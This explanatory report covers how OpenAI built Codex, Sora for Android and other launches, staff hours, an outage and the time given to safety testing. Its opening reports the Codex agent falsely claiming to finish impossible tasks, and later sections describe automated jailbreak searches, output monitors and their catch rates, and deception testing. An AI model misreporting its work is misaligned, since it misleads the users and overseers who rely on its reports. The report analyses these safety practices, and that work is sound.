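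False reports of success were the hardest problem. In early testing, the agent often said it had completed impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. After training that penalised such reports, it admitted failure in 85 per cent of the artificial test cases, up from 15 per cent. The version that went to customers still got about one in seven of these cases wrong.

OpenAI skipped most of the testing for catastrophic risks because it had already assessed o3 under the Preparedness Framework. Codex-1 performed about as well as o3 on programming benchmarks, and the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews these assessments internally, decided that codex-1 did not reach the "High" level in any of the three categories OpenAI tracks. Adapting a model that has already been tested can save a lot of time. But skipping the tests is safe only if the new version is no more capable than the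 old one, and similar programming scores can't establish that for every kind of risk.

The addendum doesn't date the safety work or name the people who did it. If the team's four researchers did most of it, that work is already in the 119 person-weeks. If other staff did it, the launch took more work than French-Owen's figures include. The lack of internet access was the most useful safeguard and one of the simplest. OpenAI listed it as a protection against three of the four dangers, and let users remove it 18 days after launch.

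### The 78,000 pull requests

French-Owen writes that Codex generated 630,000 public pull requests in the 53 days after its launch, or about 78,000 for each of the team's eight engineers. Divided among all 17 team members, that is about 37,000 each.

But Codex wrote those pull requests for its users, so the total depends mainly on how many people tried the product and how often. If 80 engineers had built the same software, the number per engineer would have been a tenth as large. The figure also doesn't account for whether the changes were good or anybody accepted them. French-Owen offers it as a sign of impact, and it does show impressive reach, but it hardly measures the engineers' productivity.

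Researchers who independently counted Codex's pull requests found that most went to obscure projects. The dataset in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) contains 411,621 of them, from 41,619 developers in 53,702 codebases. This is lower than French-Owen's total, probably because the researchers collected their data earlier or searched differently. Only 2,686 went to projects with more than 500 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. Codex opened about 17 times as many pull requests as Devin, a rival agent, across GitHub as a whole, but Devin was slightly ahead in the popular projects, with 2,729.

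Stars are a crude guide to importance, because a company may depend on public code that hardly anyone has starred. French-Owen also points out that his total excludes private codebases, where much commercial programming happens. Still, many of the 630,000 probably came from people trying a new tool on their own small projects.

In two counts, most Codex pull requests were accepted. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) sampled projects with at least 100 stars and found that 77.9 per cent of 2,002 Codex pull requests were accepted, the highest rate of five agents, although the data for each agent covers a different period. Willison (2025), in *aavetis/PRarena*, described a project that counts agents' pull requests every three hours. He ran a similar search on 1 October 2025 and found 1.9 million pull requests from Codex, of which 1.6 million had been merged.

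These rates probably overstate how well the product works, because users see the agent's work before opening a pull request and can throw away the failures. The totals probably miss some use of the product, because users could also copy changes straight into their code without a pull request, which Willison warned a search like his can't detect.

### Why a small team could do it

French-Owen mainly credits the people. He calls the group senior, says nobody needed much direction, and thinks the team would have failed without them. They still needed a good deal of coordination, which is easier among 17 people than among 100. The ChatGPT team also helped by lending two experienced engineers when the launch date was at risk.

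Having researchers on the team probably saved time as well. In 2023 Morikawa told Gergely that features such as web browsing had reached ChatGPT's users quickly because the researchers behind them worked beside the engineers. He called this mix of design, engineering, research and product "DERP". OpenAI had avoided the usual arrangement, in which researchers finish a model and then hand it to a product group. The Codex team included all four roles, so its engineers could presumably build the product while its researchers were still improving the model.

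The Codex team also had a lot of existing software to build on. Morikawa's ChatGPT group had started in 2022 with its own codebase and servers, and took between three and five months to reach a public launch. The Codex team instead added its product to the programs that already ran ChatGPT. French-Owen says his team departed in some places from ChatGPT's basic design, in which everything is a message in a conversation, but reused much of the existing code. Because Codex was part of that monolith, five people spent a long night before the launch waiting for all of it to update.

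Feature flags made that night less risky than it sounds. The program checks a flag before showing a feature, so engineers can deploy code with the flag off without anyone outside the company noticing. They can turn it on first for their own accounts, then for one group of customers, and later for everyone. Deploying Codex took most of a night, but turning it on took a moment, and the team could have turned it off just as quickly without another deployment. OpenAI probably also used flags to give Codex to Pro subscribers first and Plus subscribers 18 days later. Morikawa had named "uncoupled, incremental releases" as one of his six reasons for ChatGPT's speed.

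Turning off a feature flag can't undo what happened while it was on, though. If an agent had leaked a customer's code in its first hour, turning off the flag would have prevented only later leaks.

ChatGPT's audience was the advantage a start-up would find hardest to copy. French-Owen had never seen a product gain so many users just by appearing in a sidebar, and it struck him that a consumer company could release a product and have traffic on the first day. Before the launch, the team had to forecast how many GPUs it would need to serve those users. He learned to start from how quickly users should get an answer and work back to the hardware, and he found that each new version of a model could completely change the calculation. Another company could have hired eight excellent engineers and used feature flags, but it would not have had o3, the GPUs or ChatGPT's users.

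### ChatGPT Images and Sora for Android

OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, a few days before the Codex sprint began. Orosz lists five other launches earlier that month. ChatGPT's head of engineering, Sulman Choudhry, told him that the team had prepared for about as much growth as DALL-E 3, an earlier image generator, brought in 2023. Instead, 100 million people signed up in the first week, and users made 700 million images. OpenAI had planned to release the feature to paying customers and then to free users on the same day, but it delayed access for free users and began letting them in gradually on 27 March.

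The team did its fastest engineering on Images after the launch. In the first version, a server had to finish any image it started, and the job held its share of GPU and memory until it was done, so the system couldn't save requests for quieter hours. On the first or second night, the team decided to build a version that could queue requests, and a group of engineers wrote it over a few days and nights while others kept the site running. After that, when demand was too high, free users' requests waited for spare capacity. Choudhry describes this as giving up speed to keep the feature available.

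Choudhry said that the system checks each image against OpenAI's content rules as it draws, and stops if the image breaks them. He didn't explain in that description how staff had tested the checks. The engineers who rebuilt the system in a few nights would have had to make sure the checks still worked in the new version, with far more people using it than anyone had planned for.

The Android version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a better test of how small a team can be. Hum and Marsan, two of its engineers, describe the project in *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (2025). Four engineers worked on it from 8 October to 5 November 2025. OpenAI's employees could use it after 18 days, and the public got it ten days later. That is 16 engineer-weeks, compared with 56 for Codex. Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* (2025) gives the same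 team size and duration, but Marsan was one of its sources, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds that Marsan shattered his wrist in a bicycle race partway through and, unable to type, instructed Codex by voice.

Hum and Marsan estimate that Codex wrote about 85 per cent of the app. They first asked it to build the whole app from the iPhone version, but gave up because the result worked but was unreliable and unpleasant to use. They then designed the structure themselves and wrote several typical features by hand as examples. For any large change, they had Codex study the existing code and agree on a plan with them before it wrote anything. At the busiest point, several sessions ran in parallel, each on a different part of the app, and the engineers spent more time reviewing code than writing it.

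Most of the hard decisions had already been made for the iPhone app, however. Sora's servers were running, there was a small internal prototype for Android, and people had registered in advance. Much of Codex's work was translating working code from one programming language to another, which it does well. The 28 days therefore show how fast four people can move a finished design to a new kind of phone. Inventing a product might take much longer. Hum and Marsan say that an app like this would normally occupy many engineers for months. That may be true, but they were writing on the website of OpenAI, which sells Codex. They also say that they built the app to be easy to maintain, but there was little time to test that, because OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, less than six months later.

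| Launch | Builders and time | Already in place | Safety work in the engineers' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images, March 2025 | A group of engineers rebuilt it in a few days and nights after launch | Months of load testing and work on separating systems | Checks that stop an image if it breaks content rules |
| Codex in ChatGPT, May 2025 | About 8 engineers in a team of 17; seven weeks | The o3 model, the container service, ChatGPT's users | None in French-Owen's story of the launch, though OpenAI published its own report the same day |
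| Sora for Android, November 2025 | 4 engineers; 28 days | The iPhone app, the servers, a small prototype | None; it covers code review, automated tests and crashes |

The lack of safety work in these accounts is weak evidence that none took place. French-Owen discusses OpenAI's safety work elsewhere in his essay but leaves it out of his story of the Codex launch, and the addendum shows that staff did such work for that launch. Engineers tend to write about their own jobs for other programmers. Sora's filters for forbidden videos probably ran on the servers and covered both kinds of phone, so the Android team may have had little to add. The omissions do suggest that the people building these products thought of safety as their colleagues' job.

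### What coding agents changed

By February 2026 the Codex team was building Codex largely with Codex. The team estimated that the agent had written more than 90 per cent of the code in its new desktop app. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Orosz that a typical engineer on the team ran four to eight agents at once. One might review code while another wrote a feature and a third looked for security faults. The team released a new internal version up to three or four times a day and a public one every few days.

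Projects also became smaller. In *How OpenAI's Codex Team Works and Leverages AI* (Ojstersek, 2026), Sottiaux said that the most successful ones usually came from two or three people. Sometimes one engineer handled a project from planning through launch to the changes users asked for afterwards. The team expected new engineers to get code into the live product on their first day, while a traditional team might allow a week. In a one-hour testing session, staff reported over 100 bugs. The team's only product manager sorted them with Codex as they came in, and engineers fixed most of them within 24 hours.

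But the team as a whole had grown to about 40 people, more than twice its size at the launch nine months earlier, because it now looked after several products. So agents seem to have reduced the number of people needed for one feature, and OpenAI used the extra capacity to build more features. The team still had one product manager and two designers, as in French-Owen's count, so nearly all the growth was in technical staff.

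*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the experiment in which OpenAI has taken this approach furthest. Starting in late August 2025, Lopopolo's team built an internal product under the rule that no human would write any of the code. Three engineers, later seven, produced about a million lines in five months. He estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but he doesn't explain how he reached that figure. Agents can produce long code with little effort, so the number of lines isn't much of a guide to the time saved. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what he calls "AI slop", until it wrote rules that let agents do most of the cleaning. Hundreds of employees used the product and a few outsiders tested it, but the team did not launch it publicly.

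The speed came partly from removing checks. People on Lopopolo's team could review a change before it was merged but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. When a test failed now and then for no clear reason, the team often reran it instead of holding up the work. "Corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," he writes. He concedes that this approach would be irresponsible on a team that produced code more slowly, and that other projects shouldn't expect it to work without a similar investment in tools.

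Two months earlier, Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, had summed up an OpenAI event with the principle that humans stay fully accountable for every line that ships. The two positions are compatible if a person can answer for code that nobody has read. That seems like weak accountability, though it may be enough for an internal tool.

Sottiaux made a similar argument to Ojstersek, that mistakes now do the team much less harm because Codex is always there to fix them. He is surely right about a misplaced button. But a mistake that exposes a customer's data or helps someone write malicious software does as much harm as it did before, however quickly the team repairs the code. His argument is therefore a good reason to relax the checks on most changes, but not the ones that the Codex addendum describes.

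In all these accounts, writing code is no longer the slow part. Hum and Marsan always had changes waiting for review, and found that the delays came from making decisions and giving feedback. Lopopolo ran short of people to check that the product worked. Much safety work also depends on people, since experts have to choose the test cases and an advisory group has to weigh the results. If the coding for a launch shrinks from seven weeks to four and the safety work takes as long as before, the launch will have to wait for the safety work unless that work starts earlier.

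Agents could shorten some of this work. Sottiaux says that about nine in ten comments from the team's AI code reviewer are valid, a rate equal to or slightly better than a human's. Hum and Marsan found Codex unusually willing to write tests, though not all the tests were deep. An agent could also rerun old safety tests on each new version overnight. Lopopolo, Hum and Marsan describe agents that look for bugs, but none of them mentions using agents to check whether a product could help someone do harm.

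## Working hours, on-call duty and strain on the systems

Agents now write most of the Codex team's code, but people at OpenAI still report very long weeks. In the fullest signed account, on calv.info, French-Owen writes that a newborn woke him at 5:30 each morning of the Codex sprint and that he was heading back to the office at seven. Most nights ended at 11 or midnight, so he can't have slept much more than six hours. If he spent three or four hours of each weekday on meals and travel, he still worked 60 to 65 hours before the weekend.

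He calls the launch one of the highlights of his career and says the pace reminded him of Y Combinator, a programme for new start-ups. He also thanks Leah, who did most of the childcare during the late nights. He says other teams kept a steadier pace, so his hours indicate how a launch team works but probably not how most staff do.

### Weeks of 70, 80 and 90 hours

Press reports suggest that he was not unusual among people close to a launch. In the summer of 2025 Futurism, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI employees often worked up to 80 hours a week. The figure is hard to interpret, because "up to 80" would also be true if most people worked 50 hours and a few worked 80.

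At about the same time, OpenAI gave its staff a week off. According to TechRepublic's *'Not Sitting Idly By'*, the plan was to pause most operations while leaders stayed on call, and executives warned that Meta might use the break to press employees to accept job offers. Meta had just hired at least eight OpenAI researchers in about a week. Gizmodo confirmed that the shutdown went ahead and interpreted it as a retreat in a fight over talent rather than concern for employees' health. Both motives could have applied, since leaders who hoped a week's rest would help keep people presumably thought they were tired. ChatGPT still had to be kept running that week, so some engineers probably did not get the full break.

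The most recent figures come from a BBC story of August 2026. According to Digital Trends' summary, *Tech giants are gaga over AI*, a former technical employee of OpenAI worked roughly 70 hours a week and sometimes used weekends to catch up. Workers at OpenAI and Anthropic said that the most intense release sprints could exceed 90 hours in seven days. A Russian summary, *Сотрудники OpenAI и других техногигантов рассказали о неделях до 90 часов* (2026), adds that the former employee described regular crisis meetings. It cautions that the 90-hour figure comes from staff accounts and that neither company has confirmed such a schedule. Neither company replied to the BBC.

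People unhappy at work may be more willing to talk to a reporter, which could push these figures up. But French-Owen liked the work and described similar hours, so weeks of 70 hours or more during a launch are fairly well supported. Nobody has published average working hours for the whole company.

Long weeks are also common elsewhere in the industry, which makes it harder to blame OpenAI alone for their effects. Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming the norm at AI start-ups. When the engineer Hieu Pham left OpenAI in February 2026, he wrote that he was burnt out and that his mental health had suffered, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI engineer quits, citing burnout*. He had previously worked on the Grok-3 model at xAI, and he was describing the effects of years of intensive work.

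AI tools have not obviously shortened the working day. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a technology company of 200 people. According to Digital Trends, employees who used generative AI worked faster but also attempted more and let work spread into their breaks, often without a manager asking them to. According to the Russian summary, the saved time can go to extra tasks, switching between them, and checking what the AI has produced. The finding may well apply to an engineer on the Codex team who supervises four to eight agents at once, since that involves a lot of switching and checking, though the Berkeley team studied a different and much smaller company. OpenAI has proposed that employers try a 32-hour week as AI makes staff more productive.

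### On call

Engineers take turns on call after a launch because a live product can fail at any hour. Monitoring software tracks measures such as the share of requests that fail, and sends an alert, or "page", to the on-call engineer's phone when one crosses a limit. The engineer then has to find the cause, contain the damage and decide who else to call in.

At OpenAI, the people who build a system generally seem to be on call for it, whereas some companies give this duty to a separate operations department. In a job advert copied on the recruitment site Arc, OpenAI wrote that the team, "like all other teams", was responsible for the reliability of what it built, including an on-call rota. OpenAI also advertised for a resilience engineer to join a rota that keeps its systems available around the clock. Engineers who expect their own bugs to wake them have a good reason to write fewer, but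 they may go straight from finishing a sprint to answering pages about what they launched.

In the podcast interview *Scaling ChatGPT*, Morikawa described one such night. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a tweet, and on launch day traffic rose a little and then tapered off. At four the next morning, on-call staff started getting paged. All the new traffic was coming from Japan, and the team suspected an attack. In fact, ChatGPT was spreading through Twitter, and people in Japan had woken up first. By the time Americans were awake, the servers were overwhelmed.

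The usual remedy is to add servers, but GPUs were limited and OpenAI had no spare ones. The team had prepared a page that told visitors the service was full and let new people in as others left, which Morikawa compared to a bouncer at a club. Earlier products had used a waiting list, partly for safety reasons, but Morikawa told LeadDev that OpenAI had deliberately launched ChatGPT without one. Ben Lloyd Pearson, the podcast's host, asked whether he would have prepared differently had he known. Morikawa thought perhaps not, because he would have feared spending a huge amount of time on load testing and perfecting the product before anyone used it. That approach is sensible for a product that may well flop, but if the product succeeds, the people on call have to deal with the overload.

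Scarce GPUs also made the job harder. Morikawa told Orosz in *Scaling ChatGPT* that he was used to keeping processors about 80 per cent busy and letting the cloud add machines automatically. OpenAI had no more machines to add, and measuring how busy a GPU was proved misleading, because it showed only whether the GPU was doing some arithmetic, when the real limit was often its memory.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, using all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Without a shortcut, the work grows with the square of the length, from about 10,000 operations for the 100th token to about a million for the 1,000th. ChatGPT avoids most of this by storing earlier calculations in the GPU's fast memory, which many users share. When that memory fills up, the system discards the conversations that have been idle longest, and if one of those users returns, the GPU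 has to redo the calculations for the whole conversation. More users can therefore mean more work per user, and an engineer watching only the old measure might see nothing unusual until the service slowed down.

The team eventually settled on two better measures: how full this memory was and how many requests each GPU was handling at once. Even then the bottleneck kept changing, because summarising an essay strains the hardware differently from writing one, and each change to the model or the product could undo what the engineers had just worked out.

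Morikawa was describing roughly ChatGPT's first year. ChatGPT's engineering leaders told Orosz that by the spring of 2025 they had gone from "GPU constrained" to "everything constrained". During the launch of ChatGPT Images, file storage hit its limits, and the login and signup systems nearly failed. On the sixth day, a million people signed up in one hour. When systems are strained, the team's rule is to let answers slow down before turning people away, as with the queue for free users' images.

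New features add to the load. In its advert for a *Software Engineer, ChatGPT Infrastructure*, OpenAI describes new capabilities that "ship continuously" and usage that changes from week to week. It has also looked for someone to lead its handling of incidents, whose tasks include improving the playbooks and making sure corrective actions are finished. Any large company might have such a job, so it is only a weak sign that the process was still immature.

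The only evidence that on-call duty at OpenAI is heavy comes from one night in 2022, one surge in 2025 and some job adverts. None of these shows how many pages engineers get on a typical night, how often each engineer is on call, or whether they get time off after a bad shift. French-Owen does not mention on-call duty. A service with hundreds of millions of users and constant changes very probably pages its engineers often, but a well-staffed rota could make that bearable.

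### Slow tests and a crowded monolith

French-Owen also says those engineers look after a single enormous codebase, mostly in Python, and a main server program, sa-server, that was "a bit of a dumping ground". A program becomes one when many teams need somewhere to put a feature and the existing program is the quickest place. The same monolith took several hours to deploy on the night before the Codex launch.

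He also found that continuous integration (CI), the system that automatically tests the shared copy of the code as engineers change it, broke more often than he had expected. When it was broken, an engineer whose test failed couldn't tell at once whether her own change was at fault. Each run of the tests on GPUs could take about 30 minutes, even when many tests ran in parallel and the engineer included only some of the dependencies.

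Slow deployment matters most when something is wrong. Unless the faulty code is behind a feature flag, the fix may have to go through the same several-hour process, though OpenAI may have a faster route for emergencies that French-Owen doesn't mention.

He attributes these problems to a fast-growing engineering team that had few tools, and thinks they exist everywhere and get worse with rapid growth. He also credits colleagues who were working hard to fix them. In early 2026 the Codex team was releasing several internal versions a day, but these were of a separate desktop app, so they don't show whether the monolith's problems were fixed.

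OpenAI's preference for building its own infrastructure may have added to the strain. In 2023 Morikawa told Pearson that the company relied on off-the-shelf tools, which had kept the team small and meant that new engineers already knew how to use them. French-Owen, who joined the next year, found that it strongly preferred to build its own. He trusted only three of the services on Azure, the Microsoft cloud that OpenAI runs on, and he came across an in-house version of TAO, a data system from Meta, where many of OpenAI's engineers used to work. In-house systems can suit a company's needs better than anything it could buy, but a new engineer on call will not have used them before.

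### The outage of 11 December 2024

On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, the API and Sora all went down or became very unreliable for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* attributes the outage to a routine change that added a new service to collect measurements from its servers. The change was meant to make the systems more reliable, and the outage did not involve a product launch or a security breach.

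The company runs its software on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, where machines handle users' requests. The new service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in larger clusters. The total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. A cluster 100 times larger than the one used for testing would have about 10,000 times the load.

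| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 December | Engineers try the new service on a test cluster and see no problem |
| 11 December, 2:23 p.m. | They merge the change, which starts the rollout |
| 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. | The change reaches every cluster |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts go off |
| 3:16 p.m. | Users begin to notice; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers start to move traffic away from the affected clusters |
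| 3:40 p.m. | The disruption is at its worst |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered |

The data plane can mostly run without the control plane, but OpenAI's programs depended on the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of those addresses, which kept working for up to about 20 minutes after the control plane failed. Everything looked healthy during that time, and the rollout continued. When the copies expired, programs could no longer find each other, and their repeated lookups put even more load on the control plane.

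The engineers found the cause within three minutes of the first alert, but removing the faulty service required the control plane, which was too overloaded for them to access. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked new requests to the control plane and gave it more capacity, which eventually allowed them to delete the service. Some clusters took longer to recover because so many programs were trying to download what they needed at the same time.

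OpenAI promised to roll out infrastructure changes in stages while monitoring the health of whole clusters, to give engineers emergency access to the control plane, and to test its systems by breaking them on purpose. Staging would probably have helped most. The engineers changed hundreds of clusters in 29 minutes. If they had changed one large cluster first and waited an hour, they would have seen the failure before it reached the others. It is normal to roll out a change quickly once it has passed its tests, but this one had passed them on a cluster too small to reveal the fault.

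The outage began in the middle of the afternoon and staff diagnosed it very quickly, so it is not evidence that tired people make mistakes. Fragile systems can cause tiredness, though. According to TechSpot, Amin Shali left Google in May 2026 after he saw its internal engineering systems fail more often, which he blamed on the company moving processors and memory to AI projects. He had to work overnight because of the failures, and Digital Trends reports that his sleep and health improved after he left.

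### Tired people, fragile systems and safety checks

Researchers in medicine and transport have long found that people make more mistakes after very long shifts. They mainly studied workers such as doctors and drivers, whose jobs are quite different from reviewing code or testing a model, so the size of the effect at a software company is uncertain. The Berkeley study is closer to OpenAI's kind of work, but it was about workload. The Russian summary of it recommends that companies count errors, repairs and out-of-hours work alongside speed, because measuring output alone can hide a rising burden. None of the OpenAI insiders quoted here connects a particular outage or missed danger to an exhausted colleague, so that link is inferred from how the work is done.

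Unreliable tests may be the most direct danger. French-Owen gives no failure rate, but suppose, for illustration, that one change in 100 damages a safeguard and that the tests also fail for unrelated reasons on 20 changes in 100. About one failure in 21 would then be a genuine warning. An engineer who assumed that a failure was noise and reran the test would be right about 95 per cent of the time, and would be very tempted to do so at midnight, with a half-hour wait for each run. Engineers can reduce this risk without working fewer hours by keeping the safety tests separate from the unreliable ones and forbidding launches while any safety test fails.

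An outage could also disable a safeguard. If the program that runs a model can't reach the program that checks its answers, it must either refuse the user ("failing closed") or send the answer unchecked ("failing open"). A team whose rule in a surge is to keep the product available may be somewhat inclined to fail open. OpenAI's account of the December outage does not cover its content filters, but few unchecked answers could have got out because the products themselves were down. A smaller fault that cut off only the filter would be more dangerous.

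Automated tests and feature flags can also make safety work steadier, because a test gives the same result at any hour and a flag lets one tired engineer withdraw a product. Morikawa was willing to risk server outages but was stricter about safety. He told Pearson that poor results from red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, were the main thing that delayed launches, and that good results were "non-negotiable". He was speaking for the company about ChatGPT's first year.

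Fatigue probably does the most harm to work that can't be automated. In safety testing, someone has to invent an attack nobody has tried, notice that an answer is subtly dangerous, or decide that an ambiguous result is bad enough to raise with a manager who wants to launch. People usually do this work when the model is nearly final and their colleagues have been working long hours for weeks. OpenAI's safety staff reportedly worked such hours themselves before GPT-4o launched in May 2024.

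## How much time safety testing gets before a launch

Safety staff work long hours before a launch partly because much of their work can't start until the model is almost finished, and by then the company may already have chosen a date. OpenAI's system cards describe that work in detail but rarely report how long any of it took. The card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, covers nearly every step.

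### From capability tests to the system card

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI staff test new models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches either of the framework's two levels, High and Critical, needs matching safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes seven biology tests. In one, the model answers 350 questions by virologists about laboratory work. Sol, the flagship of the family, scored 55.5 per cent, above both the 22.1 per cent average of 36 experts and OpenAI's warning line of 31 per cent. The models passed the warning line in three of the four tests of practical laboratory skill and in none of the three tests of designing proteins and DNA, so OpenAI treated them as High and not as Critical.

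OpenAI warns that safety test scores are a lower limit on what a model can do, because better prompts or longer attempts might bring out more. Extra testing time therefore tends to raise the estimate of how dangerous a model is.

Staff also test everyday behaviour, such as how often the model helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. One method is to take old ChatGPT conversations, have the new model write the last reply, and have an automated grader check it for violations. For Sol, this method predicted that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break the harassment policy. Staff can make such estimates before launch instead of waiting for real users.

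Programs now do part of the red teaming. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, tricks that work for many different forbidden requests. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for them automatically. The best one it found worked on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks despite all the safeguards. Staff strengthened the safeguards and tried again, and the figure fell to zero.

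Outside evaluators do some of the same work independently. For GPT-5.6 they included SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk; the security laboratory Irregular; and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. METR (2026), a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI models can finish alone, reports that OpenAI gave it, among other things, the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restrictions), and the model's private reasoning.

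The safeguards depend partly on these results. Sol had trained refusals, a monitor that blocks dangerous answers, and a new system that reads patterns inside the model as it writes and pauses an answer that seems to be turning harmful. The monitor caught 94.8 per cent of deliberately difficult biology examples and 81.6 per cent of cybersecurity ones. Staff put the evidence into an internal safeguards report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company decided. The system card publicly summarises that report, so the people writing it can't finish until nearly everyone else has finished their work.

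### What can start early and what has to wait

OpenAI can do a good deal of its safety work before the final model exists. For GPT-5.6, it largely reused its earlier analyses of how an attacker might use a model. It can also reuse experts' scores on the biology tests. Staff can practise on checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and outside testers can start on them too. One outside tester, SecureBio, received two checkpoints.

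A company with enough chips can run many tests at the same time. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, has 869 challenges, and OpenAI allowed the model up to six hours on each. The challenges could take 217 days if run one after another, but they can finish in an afternoon if run all at once.

The system that reads patterns inside the model is harder to prepare because the patterns differ between models, so staff have to train and tune it for each one. Staff must also repeat old attacks on the new version, since late training can weaken a refusal that worked a month earlier. After GPT-6 Astra, the successor to Sol, had finished training, staff wrote several tests of whether it respects restrictions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model therefore couldn't have trained on those tests.

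Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. One cybersecurity evaluation tested whether Sol could sustain a long investigation by having it search widely used software for flaws for days. More machines would allow more searches but would not shorten any of them. The advisers also have to wait for results before they can judge them.

OpenAI sometimes avoids a slow test by assuming that a model is dangerous. Studies in real laboratories that compare people with and without a model's help might have shown that GPT-5.6 was less dangerous than its scores suggested. Instead of waiting for them, OpenAI treated the models as High in biology as a precaution. This shortcut is sensible when the company already has the safeguards for that level. It is much less attractive at Critical, where the safeguards are newer and more expensive, so OpenAI has to do the testing to rule that level out.

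Suppose the safety tests take three days when run at the same time, and the advisers then need two days to review the results. A model that passes can launch on the fifth day. If the tests find a serious fault, staff might need five days to retrain the model, three to repeat the tests and two for another review, which would move the launch to the thirteenth day. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion. A week may be enough to confirm that a safe model is safe, but it is probably too short to fix an unsafe one, so a company that allows only a week is expecting the model to pass.

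### GPT-4o's week in May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. That summer, three people familiar with the testing told the Washington Post that some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry through the new tests to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had sent employees invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

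OpenAI put forward an unnamed member of its preparedness team, who agreed that the evaluations took place in a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Anticipating the problem, he had agreed with company leaders in April, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

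OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. The company had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them, and Held said it would allow more time in future.

Both sides agree that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Nobody in the report claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the employees had expected it to pass. They objected that the company had treated its new safety process as an afterthought. The best evidence against them is the fallback plan, which meant that a bad result could have changed which model OpenAI launched. But the plan could help only with problems that testers noticed within the week, and it didn't help the advisers, who had to weigh results that might have been ambiguous. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British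 research body, told the newspaper that outsiders have no meaningful assurance that companies follow their own policies. In this case, the public learned about the one-week testing period because employees talked about it.

Other testing lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending about six weeks after it. The later work may have covered features that OpenAI had held back, because testers used the complete iPhone app in the last of the four phases. OpenAI could therefore accurately claim extensive testing even though, as its staff complained, they had one week to test for catastrophic risks.

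William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before GPT-4o, so he must have been thinking of earlier launches, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's compressed testing was a one-off. The preparedness representative said his team was rethinking its methods and summed up the mood afterwards as "Let's not do it again."

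### Days or weeks in 2025

Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays that they sometimes had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 in 2023 had six months. One current tester called the change "reckless" because models were becoming more capable. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times's eight sources complained of fewer resources as well as less time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. All of these summaries rest on the same report, so they don't corroborate one another.

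OpenAI acknowledged to the Financial Times that its evaluations had become shorter and credited automated tests and other efficiencies, which is a plausible explanation.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut in testing time. GPT-4 was a big step beyond anything OpenAI had sold before, and the company was releasing few models then. By 2026 it was releasing one every couple of months. GPT-5.6 came out on 26 June and Astra on 3 September, 69 days later, so OpenAI could not have tested each for six months without changing its schedule. As with codex-1, a small improvement on a tested model needs less study, but nobody knows beforehand which improvements will be small. In June OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of Critical in cybersecurity, and ten weeks later it released a model that reached that level.

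The sources also complained about which version staff tested. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a brief summary of the report, says that staff often tested earlier versions and that testing for misuse, such as making biological weapons, had gaps. Testing an earlier version saves time because it can overlap with training, but the results apply to the public model only if later training changed little.

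OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models for misuse and then test how dangerous they could become. Steven Adler, who worked on tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI before leaving in late 2024, praised this promise in the Financial Times and said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping it. These tests are slow and expensive, so they are likely to be among the first cut when the schedule is short.

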